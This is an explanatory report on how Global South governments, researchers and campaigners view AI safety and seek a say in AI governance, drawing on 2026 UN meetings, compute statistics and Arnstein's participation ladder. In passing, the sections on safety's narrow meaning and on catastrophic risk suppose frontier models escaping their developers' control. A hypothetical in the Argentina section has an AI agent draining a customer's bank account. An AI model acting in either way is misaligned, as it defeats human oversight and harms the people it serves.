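# Global South perspectives on AI safety and grassroots participation in AI governance

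## Who sets the AI safety agenda, and what participation means

AI governance consists of the laws, standards, institutions and company rules that steer how people build and use artificial intelligence. AI safety is the work of preventing serious harm from it. A few governments and companies, most of them in North America, Europe and East Asia, have set most of the agenda in both fields. They choose which harms count as safety problems, which tests a new model should pass and which questions get research money, although most of the people affected by these choices live in other regions.

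Governments outside the group that sets the AI safety agenda want a say in international decisions. Patients, workers, villagers and their own organisations also want a say, and their influence is called grassroots participation. The two aims often occur together, but a government can win a seat at an international meeting and still ignore its citizens.

### Where the Global South begins and ends

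The Global South is a political and economic label, so it includes India, which is north of the equator, but not Australia, which is south of it. The group of developing economies in *Country classification*, from the UN's trade and development body (UNCTAD), can serve as a list of members. It broadly covers Africa, Latin America and the Caribbean, Asia without Israel, Japan and South Korea, and Oceania without Australia and New Zealand. UNCTAD bases membership on an older UN division between developing and developed regions rather than on income, with the understanding that each state decides for itself where it belongs.

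UNCTAD's *Classification Update* (2025) groups very different countries together as developing economies, including China, Singapore, Qatar, Chad and Nepal. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, instead classes Singapore as an advanced economy but keeps China among the emerging and developing ones.

The South's share of members in an international AI body depends on which list of Southern countries is used. Since 2024 a network has linked AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced AI systems. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), published by the British institute, AISI, lists the network's ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Two of them are Southern by UNCTAD's list, but only Kenya is by the BIS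 list. If China joined, the South's share would rise by either list, even though no poor country would have gained anything.

Some writers prefer the term Global Majority, which stresses that most of the world's people live in these regions. Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, apply it to countries in Africa, Asia, the Caribbean, Latin America and Oceania that have experienced socioeconomic marginalisation and whose communities are labelled ethnic minorities. A definition based on history is harder to use for counting. China is also a difficult case for this definition, and Okolo and Raji have to make an exception for it when they describe who lacks computing power and expertise.

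Countries in the Global South differ in their goals and starting points. Wiaterek, in *New Global Governance Window*, argues that there is no singular Global South, only many parties at the margins of global power. *The Differentiated Global South* (Cai and Guan, 2026) sorts these countries into types by their capabilities, with Pacific island and Caribbean states as examples of one type. It helps to check at least whether a figure about "the South" includes China.

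### Two meanings of AI safety

In its narrow sense, AI safety concerns the failure and misuse of advanced general-purpose models, especially frontier AI, the most capable models at a given time. Typical worries are a model that helps someone build a weapon, or one that its developers can no longer control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), to which more than 100 experts contributed, keeps roughly to this sense in reviewing the evidence on the capabilities, emerging risks and safety of general-purpose AI.

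The broad meaning of AI safety adds social, labour and environmental harm, including harm from ordinary software. For example, the African Union's 2024 AI strategy, as Okolo and Raji describe it, has four classes of risk. Environmental risks include electronic waste, carbon emissions and data centres that threaten water supplies. System-level risks cover bias, discrimination and failures of data protection. Structural risks include unemployment and unequal access to AI. Risks to African values cover misinformation and the erosion of indigenous knowledge.

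No agreed definition settles which meaning is right. The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, an expert group formed in 2023, pointed out in *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024) that standards bodies routinely use words such as "fairness" and "safety" without a shared definition. The group suggested that policymakers start from the people exposed to a risk and ask who could be harmed, where, and who should be accountable.

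The narrow and broad meanings of AI safety only partly correspond to a divide between North and South. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a largely Chinese report with a co-lead from the University of Cambridge, treats major global risks from AI and the development gap between countries as parts of one problem. Southern governments and campaigners also differ among themselves.

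The definition of safety determines who counts as an expert. If safety means the behaviour of frontier models, the relevant evidence comes mostly from people with access to the internals of those models, few of whom work in Lagos or Dhaka. If it also covers wrong diagnoses in languages the developers never tested, a nurse has evidence that an AI laboratory lacks.

### Seven countries in everything, 118 in nothing

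The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI found that 118 of the 193 UN member states were parties to none of the seven non-UN international AI initiatives it examined. Only seven countries were parties to all of them.

The sample consisted of the OECD and G20 AI principles, both from 2019; the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention between 2022 and 2024; a 2022 ministerial declaration of the Global Partnership on AI; a 2023 ministerial statement by the G7, a group of rich democracies; and declarations from the AI summits at Bletchley in 2023 and Seoul in 2024. Of the 54 states in the UN's African group, 48 had joined none of these. The same was true of 44 of the 54 states in the Asia-Pacific group, 25 of the 33 in the Latin American and Caribbean group, and one of the 23 in the Eastern European group. All 29 states in the Western group had joined at least one.

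The count of 118 countries in none of the initiatives is more reliable than the count of seven countries in all of them. Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States make up both the seven and the G7. One of the initiatives is a G7 statement, so hardly any other country could have joined them all. Two more countries joined six, and the one they lack must be the G7 statement, so without it nine countries would be in every initiative. The count of 118 would not change, because every G7 country had also joined other initiatives.

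The figure of 118 needs careful reading because the advisory body left out UN instruments, such as UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics, and regional ones, such as those of the African Union. It also counted endorsing a non-binding declaration the same as having a seat in a treaty's drafting group. For most of the seven initiatives it did include, being a party meant endorsing a text, which doesn't show whether a country helped write it. The count also covers only governments, so a country's nurses, unions and villages might have had no say in any of the seven.

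The claim that 118 countries take no part in major AI governance discussions is becoming outdated. According to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026), the UN convened all 193 member states in Geneva in July 2026 for its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, so every government now has an invitation to at least one forum. Inter Press Service was still reporting the claim as current that month.

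The figure does show who was absent while the early texts were being written, and their absence seems to have affected what the texts covered. The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI named several regional priorities that were rarely on the agendas of major initiatives, including access to computing power, the governance of training data, discrimination against marginalised groups and the use of AI in armed conflict.

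### Who builds the models and owns the chips

Companies set a good part of the AI safety agenda before any government meets. Quartz's summary of Stanford University's AI Index for 2026 gives 50 notable models released in the United States in 2025 and 30 in China. Companies based in those two countries also build most frontier models, a narrower category, according to The Next Web's (2026) coverage of the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). A panel of 40 experts who assess evidence for the UN published the preliminary report in July 2026.

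Computing power, or compute, means the specialised chips that developers need to train and run large models. Estimates of who has it depend on what is counted. The UN panel looked at the leading AI supercomputers. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* used customs and production data to work out where chips have ended up since 2022, and its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimated who owns them.

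| What the estimate covers | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Power of leading AI supercomputers, as The Next Web reported in July 2026 | about 75% | about 15% |
| Location of AI compute since 2022, from Epoch AI | 72% | about 10% |
| Ownership of AI compute at the end of 2025, from Epoch AI and Epoch AI | 71% with five companies | just over 5% |

The five companies are Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, and their joint share was 63% at the start of 2024. The Chinese figures are the least certain, since Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips made up roughly a third of China's compute through 2025. Measured by location, about 18% is left for the rest of the world, including Germany, Japan, India, Brazil and all of Africa.

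A company can use many AI chips without owning them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) shows that OpenAI was probably the largest user among five leading developers at the end of 2025, with the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips, a standard unit for such comparisons. OpenAI owns very little of that hardware and rents from cloud companies.

This concentration also affects safety. A developer decides before release which languages to test and which requests the model should refuse, and every later user inherits those decisions. That is why the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI judged that leading companies often have more direct influence over how people apply AI than most countries acting alone. Regulation is also a source of power. The European Union has only part of that remaining 18% of hardware, yet Okolo and Raji describe how its AI Act influences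 legislation far beyond Europe and puts pressure on other countries to adopt rules that fit them poorly.

### Degrees of participation

"Participation" can mean anything from receiving a leaflet to holding a veto. Sherry Arnstein, who had advised the US housing department on involving residents in urban programmes, classified the possibilities in her 1969 article "A Ladder of Citizen Participation". She argued that participation means little unless it moves power from officials to the people affected.

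Arnstein's ladder of citizen participation has eight rungs. On the lowest two, manipulation and therapy, officials stage participation to win support or correct people's attitudes. Arnstein called the next three, informing, consultation and placation, tokenism: people can listen and speak, and may get a few committee seats, but cannot make officials act on what they say. On the top three, partnership, delegated power and citizen control, people can bargain with officials, overrule them or make the decision themselves.

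Suppose a health ministry wants an AI system for its rural clinics. A nurse would enter each patient's symptoms on a tablet, and the software would rank patients in the order they should see the doctor.

If the ministry signs the contract and then puts up posters, it has informed people. Patients know that software ranks them but can do nothing about it. If the ministry publishes the draft contract and takes comments for six weeks, it has consulted people. But if the nurses' union writes that the system misunderstands the local word for chest pain, the ministry can file the letter and buy the system anyway.

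Involvement goes further. Nurses and patients join a working group, try the software in four clinics and help write the tests it must pass. Their knowledge shapes the purchase, but the minister still makes the decision, and Arnstein would probably have called this placation if the minister could overrule the group at will. The decision is shared when the contract needs the consent of both the ministry and a board that nurses and patients elect. People decide for themselves when each district's health assembly controls the money and can refuse the system or switch it off after a month of poor results.

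A higher rung on Arnstein's ladder of participation is not always better. Few patients want to spend their free time checking error rates, and some faults take a specialist to find. Arnstein also acknowledged that neither the powerful nor the powerless are a uniform group. For example, nurses may welcome a tool that saves them an hour a day, while patients who speak a minority language dread it.

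The ministry may itself stand low on the ladder, since it has power over the clinics but almost none over the foreign company that trained the model. Wiaterek separates countries that make AI policy from those that only take it, and the same distinction applies to bodies that advise on safety. The International AI Safety Report has an advisory panel with nominees from Brazil, India, Kenya and Nigeria, among others. Bengio (2026), who chairs the report, states that the panel "provided technical feedback only" and that the independent experts kept full discretion over the content. The nominees are therefore consulted but do not share in the decision. There is a decent case for this arrangement, since governments that can edit a scientific report can also weaken it.

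### Three questions for any route

Open invitations to take part in AI governance usually exclude some people. A clinic cleaner who speaks only Hausa cannot fill in a web form in English, and a nurse who has nobody to cover a shift cannot attend an unpaid two-day workshop in the capital. Selection can also skew participation, because a ministry that picks its own patient representatives can pick people likely to agree with it.

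Participants' influence depends on when they join. Before a ministry has settled on software, they can still ask whether the money would do more good as nurses' wages. Once a tender is out, they can argue about languages and tests. After the contract is signed, they can usefully report errors, but the ministry has already made the larger choices.

Decision-makers often do not have to respond to the input they receive. A ministry can thank everyone and publish nothing more. A stricter rule would require it to list each objection and give a reason for accepting or rejecting it. Participants still could not veto the decision, but a nurse who objected could take the written reason to a newspaper, a member of parliament or a court.

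## What governments, researchers and campaigners in the South want

Governments, researchers and campaigners in the Global South broadly agree that too few countries and companies control AI, but they disagree about the remedy. Some put computing power, training and money first, some want each state to build its own AI, and others put human rights first. A group of African researchers wants safety to be defined more broadly, and one of them has also argued that poor countries should worry about the most capable models. Nigeria and Argentina have objected that fear plays too large a part in the discussion.

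One government can hold several of these views, and most have explained theirs only briefly. Much of the evidence comes from two UN meetings in 2026: the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance (the UN Dialogue), held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, and the General Assembly's annual debate in New York in late September. Speakers at the General Assembly make many other requests. *Nigeria's Address At 81st United Nations General Assembly (Full Text)* (Premium Times, 2026) has two paragraphs on AI, which come after African seats on the Security Council and climate finance.

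### Access and development first

The Group of 77 (G77) is a negotiating bloc of developing countries at the UN that usually speaks jointly with China. Its *Statement on behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026), which Uruguay delivered at the UN Dialogue, called AI "first and foremost, a development issue". The South Centre, a think tank run by developing countries, used almost the same words in its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026).

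They reason that AI could help a country's clinics, schools, farms and public offices, but only if the country has electricity, internet connections, computing power, data and trained staff. A country without these also can't test AI models, because testing takes some of the same machines and skills. The G77 therefore expects countries to be divided next by their capacity to shape AI, as well as by their access to it.

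The G77 accepts transparency, human oversight and safeguards against bias as essential, but wants help putting them into practice. At a preparatory meeting on 13 May 2026, it warned against standards that many countries may lack the capacity to implement. For example, a rule that every ministry must test a model before using it costs far more in a country that has to hire foreign consultants than in one with its own laboratory.

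In Geneva, the G77 asked for capacity-building that goes beyond one-off training courses and strengthens universities, regulators and research centres. It also asked for voluntary financing, a UN Dialogue that connects countries with partners and expertise, and better coordination among UN bodies. The South Centre went further, calling for mandatory technology transfer and for a proposed Global Fund on AI to help pay for infrastructure. It also wants training data treated as a sovereign resource, which would give developing countries control over how others mine their national data and a share of the benefits. It asked for developing countries to help set safety approaches and evaluation frameworks before the tests are decided.

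*What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) collects statements made in September by governments outside China and the Western AI powers. Judith Suminwa Tuluka, prime minister of the Democratic Republic of Congo, warned that the digital divide "cannot become an intelligence divide" and backed a proposed fund for capacity-building. Tarique Rahman, prime minister of Bangladesh, asked for technology transfer, skills and affordable access.

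Putting access first can create dependence. If a foreign cloud company gives a health ministry free computing time, the ministry may find three years later that its records and software work nowhere else. The South Centre recommends open-source AI partly to avoid reliance on any one supplier, since others can adapt it and run it themselves.

Financing is another weak point, because rich countries owe nothing if it is voluntary. The G77 took a harder line on ethics at an earlier preparatory meeting on 8 May, where it argued that voluntary approaches alone could not deal with systemic risks, but it has not applied the same reasoning to the funds it needs.

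### National control over AI

India's external affairs minister, S. Jaishankar, told the UN General Assembly on 26 September 2026 that every nation has a right to shape its own AI "ecosystem" (*Nations should shape own AI ecosystems, says EAM Jaishankar at UNGA*, Business Standard, 2026). To reduce dependence, each country would develop its own models and choose how to deploy them, in line with national goals.

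Jaishankar didn't state the reasons, but other passages of the speech suggest some. He complained that the misuse of AI was sharpening bias, and that "market denial" undermined the South's right to industrialise. A country with its own models could train them on its own languages, and a foreign government would find it harder to cut off its access. India's Permanent Mission to the UN has also opposed restrictions directly, arguing in a speech to the Security Council that nobody should stigmatise technologies or restrict access to them for development.

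India has the resources to think this way, and few other Southern countries could match them. In another statement, its Permanent Mission to the UN reported that the country hosts nearly 300 open-source models and more than 2,000 datasets, and hopes to train about 10 million people a year.

Other governments also want sovereignty but mean different things by it. At the UN Dialogue, China's ambassador in Geneva, Jia Guide, defined digital sovereignty as a country's right to choose AI products without being coerced to take sides, according to Xinhua's *China calls for bridging AI divides at inaugural UN Global Dialogue* (2026). Under this definition, which suits a country with AI products to sell, a government could be fully sovereign without owning any models, chips or data centres.

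Malaysia's foreign minister, Mohamad Haji Hasan, told the UN General Assembly that the South "cannot simply become a destination for data centres" while others make the decisions. IANS's *India backs sovereign AI models at UN* (2026) reports that he also objected to developing countries supplying the water, energy and land while most of the economic gains go elsewhere.

The best objection to relying on national control comes from John Briceño, prime minister of Belize, in the same report. He shares India's worry about dependence on technologies and rules designed elsewhere, but he argued that national legislation alone could not regulate a technology that crosses every border. Belize could pass a good law on AI-generated fraud and still be unable to enforce it against a fraudster abroad or the company whose model the fraudster used. Cost also limits national control, because most countries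 have very little of the computing power that large models need.

Under the principle in Jaishankar's speech, every country has the right to develop models according to its own priorities. The United States and China can use the same principle to reject demands from India or Belize. India can support both national models and common rules, and its UN mission has called the UN the best multilateral framework for cooperation. But the principle gives no guidance on what should happen when one country's priorities put another at risk.

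### Rights and economic justice

The Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance are networks of civil society groups from developing countries. On 3 July 2026, three days before the UN Dialogue, they argued in their *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* that the emerging AI order lacks legitimacy. Communities in the South supply the minerals, land, energy and water, and workers there are badly paid to train AI models, while a handful of American and Chinese companies take the profits and make the decisions. On this view, wider access to the same system would leave the injustice in place.

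The coalitions say these companies control more than 90% of global AI data centre capacity. Epoch AI's ownership estimates are lower, but the two measures differ, and including American owners outside Epoch AI's five companies would close some of the gap.

*Southern civil society groups call for fair AI governance* (Lean, 2026) quotes the demands at greater length, including one that AI cooperation should follow the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities". The phrase comes from environmental law, where it means that all states share a duty but richer ones should carry more of it, because they have done more of the damage and have more money. Applied to AI, the principle would oblige developed countries to support infrastructure and models that people in the South run themselves.

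This principle is awkward to apply to China. The coalitions blame Chinese as well as American companies for the concentration of power. But UNCTAD lists China as a developing country, so a duty on developed countries to support developing ones would entitle China to support. If the coalitions want China to provide support instead, they would need another test, such as a country's share of the world's computing power.

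They also want a proposed UN treaty on human rights abuses by companies to become binding law and to cover the AI supply chain. They call for a worldwide moratorium on selling and using AI systems that pose a high risk to human rights, such as social scoring, spyware, autonomous weapons and remote biometric recognition, which identifies people at a distance by their faces or other features.

Another proposal is a public computing facility for researchers from developing countries, with a central hub coordinating a network of research centres. The coalitions think open-source models are not enough by themselves, because such models often depend on infrastructure that private companies control. This is a fair criticism of the South Centre's remedy, since a university can download a model for free and still have to rent chips from Amazon or Microsoft to run it.

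These proposals would need institutions to enforce them. In its May 2026 submission, *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the Global Digital Justice Forum proposed monitoring AI after its release through existing bodies such as the UN Human Rights Council, which would avoid the need for a new agency. But treaties bind only the states that accept them, so the campaigners need Southern governments to accept limits on their own powers, including a moratorium that would cover products their police forces and armies buy.

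### A wider meaning of safety

Researchers have tried to bring several of these concerns into AI safety. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) treats safety as covering significant threats to the security of people and the environment. The risks it identifies for Africa include election interference, job losses, scarce computing power, dependence on foreign companies and environmental harm.

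They sort these risks into the three categories used in the 2025 International AI Safety Report: malicious use (deliberate harm), malfunction (technical failure) and systemic risk (risks from AI's broader effects on society). They differ from the report mostly in what they put into each category.

Segun and colleagues begin their discussion of malicious use with governments rather than criminals or terrorists. Their first example is facial recognition cameras in Bulawayo, Zimbabwe, which activists fear the authorities could use for surveillance. Ugandan police claimed that similar cameras had helped them find and arrest more than 836 suspects. Activists there worried about giving this power to a government with a poor human rights record.

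The paper also describes how AI-altered audio clips and social media bots spread false stories during Kenya's 2022 election, and how deepfakes and AI-generated hate speech worsened ethnic conflict during Ethiopia's Tigray War. In Ghana, OpenAI banned ChatGPT accounts that a self-described youth organisation had used to write comments and articles about the presidential election.

Segun and colleagues also class foreign influence as malicious use. They cite Huawei's plan to invest $430 million in African data centres, Alibaba's cloud services in South Africa and the growing role of American firms such as Microsoft. Many finance ministries would welcome these as investment, but Segun and colleagues worry that African regulators will struggle to supervise services on which their countries depend.

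The case in Ghana shows an attempt to influence voters, but not that it changed any votes. In another example, false rumours led people to refuse treatment or attack health workers during an Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of Congo between 2018 and 2020. This shows how much damage false information can do in a health emergency, but the rumours didn't depend on AI. AI plausibly makes such episodes more likely, since it makes false material cheaper to produce, but the Ebola case can't prove this.

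The main argument for defining "AI safety" more broadly is that powerful countries concentrate on technical questions and may overlook social and economic effects, to which Africa is more exposed. But a broader definition makes the work less focused, because it covers both how often a model gives dangerous advice in Hausa and whether a country relies too heavily on Huawei, and a laboratory can measure only the first. A small agency could then spend its budget on whichever topic is easier or more popular with the minister.

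It would help to divide the work, with one body doing technical testing and others handling labour, competition and data protection. The African Union already has a strategy that lists a broad range of risks. In a May 2025 Brookings article cited by Segun and colleagues, Wiaterek, Abungu and Okolo proposed a more specialised body, a regional AI safety taskforce under the African AI Council.

### Catastrophic risk as a Southern concern

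A wide definition of safety can include the narrow one. Segun and colleagues include existential risks in their account of the field and regard the dangers of frontier models as universal, though unequal in their effects. Cecil Abungu, one of Segun's co-authors, had already written *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* (2024) with Marie Victoire Iradukunda and others for the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank. Segun and colleagues cite that paper where they argue that lower use of AI does not make its risks to African communities less urgent, and that scarce resources may make them more severe.

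Using little AI gives a country limited protection, because an attacker can be anywhere. Suppose someone abroad uses an advanced model to break into hospital computers. A rich country has specialists and backup systems, and may restore its services in days. A poorer one could lose patient records for good, even if none of its hospitals had ever used AI. The same reasoning applies to an engineered disease, or to a model that nobody can control.

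Some governments took such risks seriously in September 2026. Jahangir and Hendrix report that President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan of Türkiye called for a UN convention on AI. Pakistan's foreign minister, Mohammad Ishaq Dar, took calls to slow frontier development seriously, as long as a few countries didn't use the slowdown to control access. IANS reported that Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, wanted safeguards that keep people in control of AI.

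A Southern government might reasonably argue that it has more urgent things to do. If it has only one AI specialist, that person can't both attend a meeting about runaway models and check the software that decides who gets a cash transfer. The government probably has no frontier developer to regulate either, so even a minister in Malawi who is very worried about AI has little influence over developers in California.

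This is a strong argument against copying the priorities of a country that has such developers, but a weaker one against preparing for the consequences. Backups for hospital records and better detection of disease outbreaks would help after an AI-assisted attack, and also with ordinary crime and natural epidemics. A poor country can take these measures without settling how likely a catastrophe is.

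### Refusing to start from risk

Nigeria and Argentina questioned the emphasis on AI's dangers. Vice President Kashim Shettima, who delivered Nigeria's address on 24 September 2026 on behalf of President Bola Tinubu, said, "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia." In the version published by Premium Times, he compares AI to a knife, which can kill in an attacker's hands and save a life in a surgeon's. He says AI can likewise serve war or improve healthcare, education and farming, and he attributes much of the anxiety about it to distrust among people and nations.

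The knife comparison works for misuse but not for malfunction. A surgeon knows what the knife will do, but a nurse who uses software to rank patients may not know that it misreads symptoms described in Hausa, and good intentions won't correct the ranking. Nigeria's speech also contains part of a reply. A few paragraphs later, Shettima warned that no country can fully protect itself from dangers that persist beyond its borders, and he listed cyberattacks among the threats that exploit gaps between national responses.

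In its address, Nigeria objects to fear of AI but does not promise to leave the technology unregulated. It describes public investment in broadband, research and digital services, and invites the world to help young Nigerians direct AI towards human advancement.

President Javier Milei of Argentina went much further on 23 September, arguing that government control over innovation gives some people the power to limit what everyone else can create. Jahangir and Hendrix quote his commitment "to not regulate preemptively", along with tax incentives and limited liability for companies that operate with AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Milei was also competing for investment. CNN Chile's *Milei promete ante la ONU poca regulación y beneficios fiscales* (2026) reports that he said Argentina had the critical minerals, energy and talent to become the most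 competitive place in the world for developing AI. Meanwhile, Argentines were debating a bill to allow non-human corporations.

Waiting for harm before regulating can make sense because a government with little experience of a technology may write rules that stop useful products and miss the real dangers. But the policy works only if someone pays when things go wrong. If an AI agent empties a customer's bank account, limited liability may leave the customer with part of the loss and give the company less reason to prevent the next accident. Light regulation is therefore much easier to defend when companies are fully liable for the harm they cause.

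### Governments, campaigners and human rights

The most visible disagreement between Southern governments and campaigners concerns human rights. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a post on the European Journal of International Law's blog, EJIL: Talk!, points out that the G77's statement to the UN Dialogue does not mention human rights, dignity or freedom. Its closest wording is "respect for international law", in a sentence that also covers transparency, accountability and discrimination.

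The omission looks less dramatic beside the bloc's other statements from the same year.

| Speaker and date in 2026 | References to human rights |
|---|---|
| G77, 8 May | None |
| G77, 13 May | Two |
| G77, 6–7 July | None |
| South Centre, 6–7 July | None |
| Uruguay speaking for itself, July, as described by EJIL: Talk! | AI "grounded in international human rights law" |
| G77 foreign ministers, 25 September | Universal Declaration of Human Rights reaffirmed |

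The two references came in the May session, whose themes included human rights, so the G77 could hardly avoid the subject. Even then, it said only that AI development must follow international law and, in closing, that it hoped AI would respect human rights. In September, its foreign ministers' *Ministerial Declaration* (2026) reaffirmed the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, but in a general passage about the bloc's principles rather than in connection with AI.

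Uruguay read out a joint text that did not contain the words "human rights", but used them in its own national statement. The most likely explanation is that a joint text contains only what a large and varied membership will accept. The published texts don't show whether some members objected to mentioning rights or whether nobody thought it worth arguing for in a short speech about development.

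Japan's statement also made no reference to human rights, according to EJIL: Talk!, so the omission does not divide North from South. Many governments do want human rights at the centre of AI governance. Media Rights Agenda's *Freedom Online Coalition Welcomes UN Global Dialogue on AI* describes an alliance of 41 countries whose members called for AI governance firmly anchored in international human rights law.

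Governments and campaigners agree more about companies. In May the G77 asked for stronger accountability for technology firms and complained that none of the proposed themes for the UN Dialogue covered AI's environmental impact. The campaign coalitions could have endorsed both points. They and governments disagree more seriously about rules that would limit what governments themselves can do.

The G77 and the coalitions differ most clearly on surveillance. On 8 May the G77 expressed concern about the "misuse of AI for surveillance and manipulation", while the coalitions want an indefinite moratorium on the sale and use of remote biometric recognition. The Ugandan police could keep their cameras under the G77's wording by arguing that catching suspects is a proper use. The moratorium would require them to switch off any system that identifies people at a distance, however many arrests it had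 led to.

They also differ over who should control data. The South Centre wants developing countries to decide how others use national data. The coalitions accept a role for national development goals but, as Lean reports, also want communities to have rights over the use and reuse of their data, with safeguards for collective privacy. If a foreign company wanted clinic records to train a diagnostic model, national control would let the health ministry negotiate a price, while community rights would let the villages described in the records refuse, even if the ministry liked the offer.

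Governments and civil society groups also differ over minerals, since mining can strengthen a government's position in international talks but poison the water of people who live nearby. According to Jahangir and Hendrix, South Africa's foreign minister, Ronald Lamola, linked Africa's claim to a say in AI rules to its critical minerals and to the need to process more of them on the continent. Argentina advertised its minerals to investors. In Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report*, civil society groups say the burden of extraction falls disproportionately on developing countries. They want compulsory environmental and human rights impact assessments, with affected communities taking part.

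### Who can claim to speak for the South

The G77's ministers say that the bloc and China together represent two thirds of the world's countries and people. No other group in this debate has a comparable claim to speak for Southern states, and the G77's members can vote at the UN and sign treaties. But China has about a sixth of the world's people, so without it the bloc's share of the population would fall from two thirds to about half.

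A joint statement also hides disagreements among members. Argentina belongs to a bloc that considers voluntary approaches insufficient, but its president promises not to regulate in advance. India asserts the right to build national models, while Belize stresses the limits of national law. The G77's text doesn't show how strongly each member supports it.

Smaller groups can reach agreement more easily, but they are less representative. In September 2026, India chaired a meeting of "Like-Minded Global South Countries and Friends" (Hindustan Times, *AI must not create new divides, Jaishankar tells Global South*, 2026). Agreement within a group selected for shared views can't show that the South as a whole agrees.

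Governments represent citizens poorly where elections are unfair or opposition is dangerous. Segun and colleagues note that many African leaders have no record of tolerating opposition. Campaigners can raise abuses that those leaders would rather ignore. The public did not elect the campaigners, though their joint statement ends with an appeal to do justice to "the people of the South". Their claim to represent people is strongest when they speak for particular groups, such as workers or communities near a mine, that chose them or can correct them. Researchers offer evidence but have no public mandate either. Several of the African agenda's 25 authors work at universities in Oxford, Cambridge and Luxembourg.

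Opinion surveys can show whether the public shares any of these priorities, but the results depend on how pollsters find people. Online surveys leave out people without internet access, who can be a large part of the population in a poor country and tend to be poorer, older and rural. Weighting the answers by age or income only partly corrects this, because a 60-year-old farmer who fills in web surveys may not think like one who has never been online. Interviews at home reach more people but cost more.

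The wording of survey questions also matters. Someone who has never knowingly used AI may have no view on "AI safety" but a firm opinion about whether a computer should decide who gets a food allowance. Asking people only whether they feel excited or worried about AI can't show whether they want cheaper access, national models or a ban on police cameras. It would be more useful to ask them to choose between these and to name what they would give up.

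## Arguments for and against wider inclusion

Rich countries have often negotiated AI rules among themselves, and people who want wider participation in those talks give four kinds of reason. Anyone a rule binds or harms should help make it (legitimacy). A rule that stops at a border may not work (effectiveness). People who live with a system notice faults its developers miss (knowledge). And Southern countries have minerals, markets, data and votes that others need (bargaining power).

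These reasons support different kinds of inclusion. A vote gives a country or group a share in the decision, and sometimes the power to block it. A hearing lets that country or group argue its case before the decision and get a reasoned answer, but others decide. With information-sharing, the parties only exchange test results, warnings and accident reports.

### Legitimacy

AI systems released in one country affect people in many others. In *The Case for Including the Global South in AI Governance Discussions*, Adan gives the example of a system that can spread misinformation and that people may use anywhere in the world. She adds the moral premise that countries should have a say in rules that will affect them deeply. If both claims are true, early talks that left out most of the world were unfair, even if they produced sensible rules. Mia Mottley, prime minister of Barbados, applied the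 same principle at the UN in September 2026, calling for "rules that every State has had the opportunity to shape", as Jahangir and Hendrix report.

The moral premise supports a stronger claim for people bound by a rule than for people only affected by it. A state that must obey a rule has a good claim to a vote on it. American interest rates affect borrowers in Kenya, but hardly anyone thinks Kenyans should vote on them. People who are only affected have a claim to a hearing where they can describe the harm before the rule is final.

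Legitimacy may also make governments more likely to follow an agreement. In *Bridging the International AI Governance Divide*, Podar, Baffour and colleagues, writing as young advocates from mostly Southern countries, warn that governments may dismiss an agreement made without the South as neo-colonial and ignore it. They cite as a precedent the UN's Global Compact for Migration, which several states abandoned in 2018. This is a poor example, because those states included Hungary and Australia, which had not been excluded from the talks.

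A common objection is that including a government does not necessarily mean its people are represented. *At the Tensions of South and North* (Png, 2022) describes a dispute over Kenya's national identity system. The Nubian Rights Forum and the Kenya Human Rights Commission took legal action, arguing that the system violated constitutional rights to privacy, equality and non-discrimination. At an international meeting on digital identity, Kenya's official delegate would have represented the government these groups were challenging.

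This objection is correct, but it doesn't favour a smaller meeting. Excluding the Kenyan delegate would not help the Nubian Rights Forum take part, and the remaining governments would answer to voters elsewhere. The objection does mean that a seat for the state meets only part of the moral claim. Citizens would also need their own access, or a government that had to consult them before it voted.

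### Effectiveness

If rules differ between countries, companies can move risky work to those with the weakest rules. Podar and colleagues compare this to the 1980s and 1990s, when rich countries shipped toxic waste to poorer ones with weaker environmental laws, until governments adopted the Basel Convention to control the trade. Png describes a similar practice in which companies test early versions of software on people with little legal protection. One of Png's examples is Cambridge Analytica, which used its election analytics in Kenya and Nigeria before using them in Western democracies.

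One argument against wider inclusion is that a few countries make the most capable models, so those countries might be able to control most of the risk themselves. Adan, who wrote before the 2023 Bletchley summit, takes this objection seriously and also acknowledges that rules can spread from a small group. Many countries borrowed from the EU's data protection law, and a plan for a global minimum corporate tax began in the OECD and G20 before growing to more than 130 countries.

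One of Podar and colleagues' examples supports the objection. In 2008, Chinese producers sold milk and infant formula containing melamine, a toxic chemical, which harmed more than 300,000 children and led 24 countries to impose bans. Podar and colleagues conclude that weak regulation anywhere endangers everyone. But the weak regulation was in the producing country, and better inspections there would have protected all the importers. Strict rules in the United States and China could likewise protect Malawi from many dangerous models, even if Malawi had no AI law.

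Adan replies that capabilities spread as development gets cheaper and technical knowledge circulates. Biological design tools already need relatively little computing power, so people in many countries may be able to build them. If one government fails to stop the publication of a tool useful for weapons, the whole world could be affected. The objection is therefore stronger for the largest general-purpose models than for small specialised ones.

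It also assumes that the few countries are willing to act. At a UN Security Council meeting on 23 September 2026, Michael Kratsios, speaking for the United States, said that rapid progress at the frontier was no reason to pause, and Russia's representative wanted each state to decide its own controls (尚 and 谭, *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, 2026). The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) adds that the United States rejected international controls while China called for shared governance.

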